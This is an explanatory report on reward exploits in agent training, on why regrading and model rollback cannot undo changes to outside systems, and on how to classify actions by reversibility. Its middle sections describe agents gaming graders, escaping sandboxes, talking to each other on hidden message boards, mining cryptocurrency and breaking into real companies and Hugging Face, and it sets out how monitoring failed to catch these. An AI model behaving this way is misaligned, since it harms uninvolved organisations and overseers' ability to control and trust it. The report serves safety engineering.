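# Reward exploits that change real systems during training: what regrading cannot undo and how to contain it

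## What regrading and model rollback restore, and what they leave changed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models now use this method to train agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser, a database or an e-mail account. A chat model in training produces only text, which the developer can discard, but an agent in training can also delete files, place orders and send messages. These actions take effect when the agent performs them, whatever score it later receives.

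Agents sometimes earn a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. A developer who notices can correct the score and go back to an earlier copy of the model. Both steps affect only the training process, so if the agent deleted a file along the way, the file stays deleted.

### How an agent learns from its episodes

*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering training runs after crashes, describes training as a repeating cycle. First, the agent produces a batch of episodes. An episode is one attempt at one training task, from the first action to the score, in which the agent writes text, calls tools and reads the results until the task ends. The median episode in the paper's measurements lasted 460.8 seconds. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then gives each episode a numerical score, the reward. Finally, the training software updates the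 model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the updated model produces the next batch. The software also periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume.

In its simplest form the update looks like this:

θ′ = θ + η · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) · ∇ log p(actions in episode i | θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Rᵢ for the reward of episode i, b for a baseline such as the average reward of the batch, and η for the step size. The last factor points in the direction that makes the agent's actions in episode i more probable. An episode that scores above the baseline therefore makes the model more likely to repeat those actions, and one that scores below it makes the model less likely to. Current algorithms refine this rule in many ways, but in all of them the reward is only a number, with nothing to show whether the agent earned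 it by doing the task or by a trick.

A trick like this is a reward exploit, a way of earning reward without doing the task as its designer intended. AI laboratories usually call it reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes an example from training. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could test inputs against the hidden library to check its own version. It found a flaw that let it write files into the library's environment, used this to reach the library itself, and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded the copy, and the training update reinforced the behaviour.

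Such episodes make up a small share of a run. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training logs for the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Attempts to get around network restrictions appeared in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The review also flagged about 0.2% for gaining more access inside the training environment than the task allowed. Even low rates matter when the tools act on real systems, because runs are long, and a rate of 0.01% over a million episodes comes to 100 successes.

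### Records, model and outside state

An episode can change the records, the model and outside state. The records hold the episode's score and its log of what the agent wrote and what the tools returned. The model holds whatever it learned from the update. Outside state is everything else the episode can change, from a scratch file in the sandbox (the isolated computing environment where the agent's actions run) to a stranger's bank balance. The records and the model make up the reward channel, the whole route by which an episode affects training. Repairs to this channel are dependable because the developer owns all of it and can copy it at will.

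In a hypothetical example, a shop trains an agent on its live refund desk. Each episode gives the agent three open tickets from customers requesting refunds, and the grader counts closed tickets. The designer expects the agent to check each claim against the shop's rules, pay or refuse, and close the ticket. It does so in 9,800 of 10,000 episodes. In the other 200, or 2%, it refunds everyone without checking, because customers who get refunds don't argue and their tickets close at once. In each of those 200 episodes, the agent sends three $40 refunds that the rules do not allow and three emails announcing them.

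After someone in accounts notices the problem, the designer writes a better grader that checks every refund against the rules, then uses it to rescore the 10,000 logged episodes. This process, called regrading, changes 200 scores and needs no new episodes. It does not reverse the 600 refunds, worth $24,000, or remove the 600 emails from customers' inboxes.

Regrading corrects the 200 wrong scores in the log, but it does not reverse the changes the training software has already made to the model's parameters using those scores. Reversing them requires model rollback, which means returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit took hold and resuming training from there with the corrected grader. The restored model no longer refunds everyone, but rollback does not recover the $24,000.

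Regrading and model rollback do not restore the outside state W. An action changes W to a new state W′ that depends on W and the action. W′ does not depend on the reward R or, once the agent has acted, on the parameters θ. Replacing R or θ afterwards changes what the agent will do next but does not reverse the change to W.

Regrading also corrects only the exploits that the new grader can recognise. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of training runs detected about 90% of a varied set of known reward exploits often enough to rate them as severe. The missed exploits included cases where the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, and one where it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The 200 in the refund example likewise counts only the exploits that somebody found.

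Sometimes, though, only the score is wrong. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports training experiments that used the benchmark's automatic checker as the reward. On search tasks, where a successful agent should make only one change to the environment, the agent learned to fill that tool call with strings resembling increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model judging the call, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped the exploit. This kind of fault calls for a better grader, and for a model rollback if the behavior has become ingrained.

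### What a reset can and cannot reach

Repairing state outside the model takes a reset, which returns an environment to its recorded starting state between episodes. For much of the history of reinforcement learning, resets hardly needed discussing. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, notes that the classic textbook dealt with games and control problems in which an agent takes thousands of small steps in a simulator that anyone can reset at will. Robots are harder to reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for robots that learn without human resets, concerns states from which a robot cannot return to the task, and uses a simulator to identify them. Software agents fall somewhere between, because an engineer can copy the files in a container (a common kind of sandbox) but not a customer's inbox.

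Even inside the sandbox, a saved copy may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues define the state of an episode at a given step as the log, the sandbox's files and its running processes, and they compare what common tools capture. The log preserves only text. A code repository preserves committed source code but can miss installed packages, build products and untracked files. A snapshot of the container's disk layer omits running processes, and a process checkpoint omits the files. Belayer captures files and processes at the same moment and ties them to the matching point in the log. Its guarantee covers only the sandbox. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sandbox blocks all writes to the outside, and they exclude setups in which the agent can write to remote services.

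Restoring only some of the state can make matters worse. Suppose the shop copied its ticket database the evening before training began. Restoring that copy reopens all 30,000 tickets, including the 29,400 that the agent handled properly. The payment company's records don't change, so the desk now lists every customer already refunded as unpaid, and the next agent or employee may pay them again. For this reason, *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring the state of agents, requires local and remote state to stay consistent with each other and with the agent's own context.

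The effects on the refund desk then come out as follows.

| | Regrading | Model rollback | Reset from the saved database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong scores | Corrected | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The learned habit of refunding everyone | Unchanged | Removed, if the checkpoint is old enough | Unchanged |
| Ticket database | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored, with the proper work lost too |
| $24,000 paid out and 600 e-mails | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

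The word "rollback" causes confusion here because writers on agents often use it for the environment. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses it to mean returning an agent's environment to an earlier point in the same task while the agent keeps a note of what went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the failed commands had damaged nothing, and going back helped only by clearing four dead ends from the agent's working text. Model rollback instead discards what the model has learned and leaves the environment unchanged.

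### Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which model rollback was enough. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward exploits. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that, unlike some others in training, did not mention a reviewer. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated both habits, and it changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

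The rollback undid the harm because the harm was in how the updates had changed the model. Code comments addressed to an imaginary reviewer and superfluous caveats are only text in a log, and Anthropic's account of the episode mentions no outside system that needed repair. Regrading alone would have been too little, since the habit of writing to a reviewer had already spread beyond the tasks that taught it. The environments also had to change, because a restored model trained on the same faulty reward would likely find the same exploit. In its risk update, Anthropic says the right response to a reward exploit found in training is to understand and patch the root cause, whether that is a wrong reward signal or a weakness in the environment.

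Even in such a favourable case, rollback discards the useful learning from those three days along with the bad, and the loss grows with every day that an exploit goes unnoticed. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency until late in training.

During training, the same model also sometimes entered placeholder data into what appeared to be live production systems, according to Anthropic's system card. If any of those systems were real, rolling back the model would not have removed the data.

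### The exploit and its by-products

Side effects arise in two ways, and whether a better grader will stop them depends on which one occurred. In the first, the change to outside state is itself the exploit. An agent on the refund desk might discover that deleting an open ticket removes it from the queue just as closing it does, and that the grader cannot distinguish the two, so deletion earns the reward. Anthropic's system card lists a similar case from programming tasks, in which the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault. Once the grader checks that the tickets or tests still exist, deleting them no longer earns the reward.

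In the other kind, the change is a by-product that no grader looked at. The 200 episodes in the example use up part of the shop's monthly allowance of outgoing e-mail, and late in the month the shop can no longer send its invoices. The agent earned no reward for using up the allowance, so correcting the reward for closed tickets prevents this damage only to the extent that it stops the exploit. An honest agent that sent too many e-mails would cause the same damage. By-products can be large. In July 2026, for example, heavy use by agents pursuing other goals caused an outage of an internal package server at OpenAI.

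Both kinds can affect training again. After the model rollback, the restored agent works at a desk with $24,000 less in its refund budget. When the budget runs out, legitimate refunds begin to fail, and an agent that does everything correctly receives a low score. This is a contaminated episode, meaning that outside state changed by an earlier exploit affected the episode's course or score. Regrading its log does not help much, because the log accurately records that the refund failed.

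Zhou and colleagues measured a comparable effect from ordinary technical faults rather than exploits. They injected failures into a training workload at a probability of 0.5%, which affected about 9% of episodes because each episode has many steps. The model's validation curves shifted visibly. In one example, the agent mistook an injected out-of-memory error for part of its task, changed course, and never reached the real bug.

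### Where the advantage ends

People who train an agent have an advantage over people who deploy one because they can choose the tasks, save copies before anything happens, and stop the run and restart from any copy. The claim to test is that this advantage ends where nobody saved the state before the agent changed it, and where other people or systems have already acted on the change.

Rollback has two separate limits. It can't restore systems the shop has no copy of, such as customers' inboxes. It also can't undo actions that relied on the altered data before it was restored. If the shop saved its accounts every hour but used the altered accounts to file a tax return the day after the exploit, restoring the accounts wouldn't correct the return. This second problem occurred in an Anthropic cybersecurity test, when 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that one of the company's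 models had published.

How far an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by what the acting party can restore or compensate with the recovery mechanisms available to it. A payment company may be able to cancel a transfer that the shop can only ask its customer to return. Reversibility therefore depends partly on how the training environment is designed. If the agent trains on a copy of the desk, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money, a reset can undo all 600 refunds, leaving only a grader to correct and some lost training time.

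## Documented cases of training and testing that changed real systems

Developers have published real cases like the refund desk example, most of them in 2026. For each case, it helps to know what state changed, who owned it, how somebody noticed, how long that took, and whether the agent was being trained or evaluated. An evaluation measures what a model can do without changing it.

In 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reported an early case that involved neither training nor testing a model. Its AI Scientist program uses existing language models to run experiments and write papers about them. In one run, the program wrote code that kept relaunching the program, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint at every step of an experiment and filled nearly a terabyte of disk. Both problems stayed on Sakana's own machines, where someone could stop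 the processes and delete the files.

### Notes on OpenAI's package server

The events that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began on a package server inside OpenAI. The server was a shared service from which sandboxes in many episodes installed software without contacting public sites. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file there on April 20, 2026.

On May 8, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. While trying to reach the documents, it left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file that its task required, so it wrote a note to the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. From May 13, agents found notes like this one and added their own requests, and the server gradually became a message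 board. The agents could write to the server without breaking in because the login for installing packages also allowed writing.

Each note changed external state, so later agents worked on a server containing messages that no task designer had put there. An episode in which an agent acted on such a message is contaminated, even if the agent would have behaved well on a clean server.

Rebuilding the server did not end the practice either. OpenAI brought up a fresh copy on July 6, after an outage, and on July 8 agents set up a new board in a different form. Those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed its training logs and found that agents had in rare cases learned to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised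 communication stayed roughly level, but more serious communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The model had therefore learned the practice, so both the model and the server needed repair.

An internal team saw the board and some forbidden internet access around May 26, two weeks after the first request and five weeks after the first file. According to OpenAI, in early July the board's existence and significance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

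On May 26, agents in a separate research workload also changed an external service, Hugging Face. They collected publicly exposed access tokens belonging to six accounts or users, created a repository on the site and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

Evaluations caused the outage. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation obtained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents added user accounts, repositories and plugins, and their heavy traffic made the server unavailable late on July 4. An alert on July 5 led responders to the break-in, and OpenAI took the server offline that day.

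Training and evaluation relied on the same kind of shared server, and the evaluation agents used a message board on theirs to exchange commands and credentials. This links the training notes from May to the failure in July, but it is not enough to blame the notes for the failure.

### A timestamp that earned a reward

OpenAI does not report which of the May notes, if any, helped an agent score higher. Another training case in its report clearly involved a rewarded exploit. An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running inside the training environment, with an "updated" time of noon on April 22, 2025. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward.

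The changes here affected a machine's permissions and one post, both of which belonged to OpenAI. A reset would reverse both if the machine returned to a clean copy before its next use. The effect on the model is harder to contain. OpenAI's review showed that this kind of probing outside the task's bounds increased during part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The company found the pattern by searching logs after the July attack, so the behavior had gone uncorrected until then.

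The problem with this shortcut is that it changed the agent's own permissions, which the task had not asked for and the grader did not check. The agent that copied the hidden software library also changed something outside its task. Some designers would still hesitate to call the permission change an exploit, because the post did show the requested time and a grader that looks only at the result would reward it. OpenAI concedes that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from exploits during training.

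### Cryptocurrency mining on ROME's training servers

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes how the team built ROME, an open-source agent for programming work. The team ran the agent in sandboxes, each with its own network restrictions. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

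The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to training. In the most striking case, it had also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

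The diverted computing time belonged to the developers, and resetting the system cannot recover it. The team also lists higher operating costs and legal and reputational exposure among the effects, but does not say how much computing was diverted.

The team's account of agents that mined coins during training does not show that mining increased their reward, though press coverage can give that impression. No prompt asked for mining, and the team writes that the tasks did not require it. Establishing a reward exploit would take a comparison of scores from episodes with and without mining on the same tasks, or evidence that mining grew more common as training went on. The team reports neither. It says the violations had no clear temporal pattern, which is weak evidence against a steadily reinforced habit.

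The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" would mean that the mining served some further goal, and the team doesn't identify one. The evidence supports calling the mining a side effect of training, but doesn't prove that it was a reward exploit.

Training could still have strengthened the coin mining. If an episode solved its programming task and also mined coins, a high score for the solution would reinforce the mining along with everything else the agent did. A by-product can therefore become more common without raising the score, and a designer who looks only for score-raising behaviour would miss it.

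### Queries to an outside chatbot, September 2026

OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes by August 18, after the Hugging Face attack. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on September 20 an agent working on an information-search task still found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The agent should have had no internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it was an internal research model in a restricted training environment.

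The change to the outside world was small. Some queries reached a service that OpenAI does not control, and OpenAI cannot take them back. The company published its report on September 25, so it knew of the incident within five days. It stopped training its most advanced models while it closed the gap. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, work resumed on October 1. OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes the offline environments the company has since moved to.

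The incident matters mostly because it happened about a month after OpenAI's August improvements and was the first unauthorised internet access the company had reported since announcing them.

### Why evaluations belong in the record

The other well-documented incidents happened in evaluations. An evaluation doesn't update the model's parameters θ, but the agent's actions still change the outside state from W to W′. The developer has no training reward to correct and no model to roll back, but the outside state needs the same repair as after a training run.

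Evaluations also show what the same agent could do in training with the same tools. OpenAI's sandbox service handled both training and evaluations. In the cases below, OpenAI and Anthropic left off the safeguards they ship with released models because they were trying to measure the models' full ability.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack on a test machine. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a "flag". Some of the tasks may be impossible, and agents assigned those tasks were especially likely to look for another way to pass.

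METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected.

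Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and put some private data in public repositories on the site. They also altered a private source repository and opened a draft change to it, which never reached production.

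The damage extended to people with no part in the test. Agents used one person's account at an unnamed storage company as a depot from July 9 to July 13 and ran code inside a customer's container at Modal, a cloud-computing company. From there they used forged access to download a 731 MB private file from a user's Hugging Face account.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An OpenAI alert on July 19 flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Responders connected that activity to the intrusion on July 20, nine days after agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

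Agents altered OpenAI's own systems too. On July 9 an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package server's storage with one of its own, so any workload requesting the trusted name could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it. On July 19 agents running a different unreleased model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage.

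When the message board returned on July 8, the server was new, and the practice seems to have come back through a model that had learned it. On July 19 the model was different, and leftovers on the server restored the access. Repairing only the model or only the server leaves the other route open.

### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. A setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the model had been told in its prompt that they were not.

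In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

The malicious package mentioned earlier came from a run of Claude Mythos 5. It stayed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure, although the company had not been its target.

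In the remaining run, an internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, which limited the damage, but the intrusion had already happened.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27, so the longest delay was roughly three months. The two organisations it had reached by the time of publication had not noticed anything.

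Anthropic argues that these cases are closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the model was told something false about its surroundings. It concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix in the next evaluation, but the owner of the database faces the same exposure whether the agent was cheating or doing its assigned exercise in the wrong place.

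### Disclosures from other evaluations and in court

OpenAI's later account of third-party cyber evaluations adds a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a test with internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Because the two agents came from different developers, neither developer could have found the whole problem in its own logs.

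The setting of some incidents remains unclear. In June 2026 agents posted messages on a German wiki, and its administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order while the agents were still running. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, one agent then created a backup page with a title beginning "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted last.

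Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. He also reports an unconfirmed claim by the research firm Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

The largest count comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its testing practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Inc. Russia lists RubyGems (a registry for software written in Ruby), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites among the organisations the suit mentions. It adds that OpenAI notified dozens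 of organisations about intrusions, most of which had not become public. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles out one company for a problem all large developers share. The figure of 80 is an allegation, and it does not show how many of the incidents happened in training.

These disclosures are not enough to estimate how common such incidents are. Calcalist reports that OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend) when it appears in training or evaluation. The record therefore over-represents companies that searched their logs and published what they found. A developer with no published incidents may have had none or may not have looked.

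Where the published accounts explain how people noticed the problem, they did so through network monitoring, a search of logs or a report from the victim. The ROME team states that its first signal did not come from training curves. A reward curve can keep rising while an agent damages something the grader never examines, so a designer who watches only the curve would learn of most of these cases late or not at all.

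| Case | Setting | What changed | Whose state | How people noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the package server, May 2026 | Training | Files and messages that later agents used | OpenAI's | Internal team, about two weeks after the first request |
| Package server failure, July 4, 2026 | Evaluation | Unauthorised accounts and settings, then an outage | OpenAI's | First alert one day after the break-in of June 26; full response on July 5 |
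| Altered timestamp, reported August 2026 | Training | Machine permissions and the time on a post | OpenAI's | Log review after the July attack |
| ROME, reported December 2025 | Training | Computing time spent on mining; a connection to an outside address | The developers' | Firewall alerts that recurred over several runs |
| Chatbot queries, September 20, 2026 | Training | Queries sent to a public service | An outside operator's | Known to OpenAI within five days |
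| Hugging Face, July 11–13, 2026 | Evaluation | Code run on 41 production workers; data and credentials copied | Hugging Face's and its users' | Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Evaluation | Production data reached, credentials taken, a package run on 15 systems | Three organisations' and the package's other recipients' | Log review on July 23–24, roughly three months after the earliest case |

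## Listing what an episode can change and whether it can be undone

In several of these cases, agents changed things that nobody had thought of as changeable. To find such things before a run, a designer can list every system an episode can reach, directly or through another system. For each system, they can record what the agent can write, spend or disclose there and who else reads its state, then classify each action by how far it can be undone.

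### Access, spending and readers

The list should start from the logins, network routes and tools that an episode receives, because the task description covers only what the designer wants done. On the refund desk, the agent has a login to the ticket database, an account with the payment company and a mailbox, and using any of these can affect other systems. The payment company moves money into customers' bank accounts, the mailbox shares a monthly allowance with the shop's invoices, and the accounts department prepares tax returns from the payment records.

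OpenAI meant agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, and enabled communication between them in only a fraction of cases. A list of intended uses would include its package server only as a source of software, while a list of places where one agent can write and another can read would also show that it is a communication channel.

Tool names can also mislead. Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading, may still change data through a function it calls. In their study, an AI assistant rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option that saves the output to a file. Groups of agents need a further check because several agents together can have capabilities that none of them has alone (*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*,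 2026).

The column for readers should include later episodes as well as people. The keys that earlier agents left behind at OpenAI mattered because a later model found them. That model came from the same family as Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A leftover file needs no repair if the designer knows that no person or later episode will read it.

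### Jim Gray's three kinds of action

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a database transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. A transfer between two bank accounts, for example, must debit one and credit the other. If both steps succeed, the transaction commits and its changes become lasting. If either fails, the transaction aborts and the system undoes any change already made.

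Some actions resist removal, so Gray sorts them into three kinds:

- An unprotected action needs no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- A protected action is one that the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts, such as an ordinary change to a database record.
- A real action cannot be undone once it has happened. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing.

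To be undoable, each protected action must leave a log record, usually of the old and new values, from which the system can restore the old one. Gray compares this log to the string Theseus used to retrace his steps through the Labyrinth. Restoring old values does not reverse every effect an episode may have had.

The same action can fall into any of the three kinds, depending on where it happens. Writing a file is unprotected in a sandbox that the training software deletes after the episode, protected on a system that keeps the earlier version, and real on a public web page that strangers have already read. The notes on OpenAI's package server looked like temporary files, but other agents could read them.

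Gray's scheme also assumes that the system hides a transaction's changes until it commits. Otherwise a second transaction might read them, act on them and commit, and the system could no longer undo the first one cleanly. An episode that works on a live system lacks this protection, because other people and programs see each change as it happens.

Gray found the same difficulty in travel booking. A travel agent may book a flight, a hotel and a rental car for one customer, and each company treats its own reservation as complete. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot erase the reservations and has to send each company a cancellation. Gray calls this kind of follow-up a compensating transaction. He suggests that if all else fails, the compensating transaction might send a person a message asking for help.

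### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi use these distinctions to sort AI agents' tool calls into five classes. For each class, they suggest a rule for how much an agent may do without permission.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
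| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone |

An action takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes assume that the call succeeds as requested, so a designer has to consider malfunctions separately.

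Exact restoration, the test for R1, requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the actor already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The refund desk's payments meet only the first condition. The log shows exactly what the agent paid to whom, but the shop cannot take the money out of a customer's bank account, and the customer may have spent it.

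The difference between R1 and R2 can be small. In one of the study's experiments, an agent created a table in a SQLite database and then deleted it. Deleting an ordinary table returned the database to its earlier state, but deleting a table that numbered its own rows left an empty internal table behind. Most users would accept that residue, so the action is compensable, though it doesn't restore the database exactly.

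Writers disagree more about whether a sent message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. The stricter reading is safer for training because a second e-mail can correct a customer's mistaken belief about a refund but can't withdraw personal data already sent to the wrong address.

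The five classes can miss a notification that a change causes incidentally. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by the change alone, and they concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance. For instance, closing a ticket might automatically e-mail the customer, so the designer should list that e-mail as a separate action.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four classes and has no separate one for recovery that needs outside help. It also gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. This ratio could help rank training tasks, but a designer still needs to know which tools make changes that can't be undone.

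### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They placed 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. The labels describe what the tools can do and do not measure how often agents do irreversible things.

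The protocol also lets toolmakers attach their own hints, such as whether a tool only reads. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and 118 differed. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33, which matters more here. Of the tools that the registry puts in R4, 25 had hints that translated to a milder class, and 10 of those had hints that indicated no effect. Either the registry or the hints could be wrong about a given tool, but a designer who relied on the hints would have checked none of those 10.

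Agreement was lower in a review of the registry's own labels, where Sufi rated 148 of 150 tools and matched the draft label for 75 (51%). For most tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Because he saw the AI's suggestions and is one of the study's two authors, the 51% measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement.

The review kept 30 of the 34 tools that the registry had placed in R4, but only one of the 31 that the registry had called restorable. It moved the other 30 to a higher class. People seem to agree more readily that something is irreversible than that they can restore it, because a claim of restoration depends on assumptions about who is watching and who has authority.

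Each R1 label should be tested on the actual system, because it can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Waghmare and Sufi ran such a test on Git, a program that records versions of code. Git's usual undo command restored the files and history after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). When the commit completed a merge of two versions, the same command lost the markers that recorded the merge in progress.

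### When a restore erases someone else's work

A restore can also succeed and still delete work that somebody added after the copy was made and wants to keep, which is the later-writer problem. Suppose an agent changes a document at noon, a colleague adds a paragraph at one o'clock, and at two the developer restores the copy from before noon. The restore removes both the agent's change and the colleague's paragraph.

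Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, using four versions of a test file for each situation. Restoring the whole saved copy erased later work every time. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit kept the later work every time, but left the agent's edit in place for a person to deal with. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when both were on the same line.

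Their database test shows how a check can miss the loss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. A check that compared only the states before and after would pass, although the new row was gone. In the Git test, a colleague committed after the agent did, so undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. These were small, artificial tests in which changes arrived one after another, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people and agents write at the same moment.

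Gray wrote in 1981 that if one transaction changes a record, a second changes it again and the first then aborts, the system should keep the second change. For quantities that only go up and down, he suggested logging the amount of each change instead of the old and new totals. Suppose the refund desk paid in store credit. A customer has $50, the agent wrongly adds $40, and the customer then earns $15, for a total of $105. Restoring the saved balance of $50 would erase the $15 the customer earned. Subtracting the agent's $40 leaves $65, which is correct. This method doesn't help with a deleted ticket or a rewritten note, and it fails if the customer has already spent the credit.

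Training makes this problem more common because many episodes run at once. If 500 of them share one ticket database, resetting it for one episode wipes out the work of the other 499 while they are still running. The list should therefore also record who else writes to each system. If an episode is the only writer to a system, restoring a snapshot is enough.

### A graded score instead of classes

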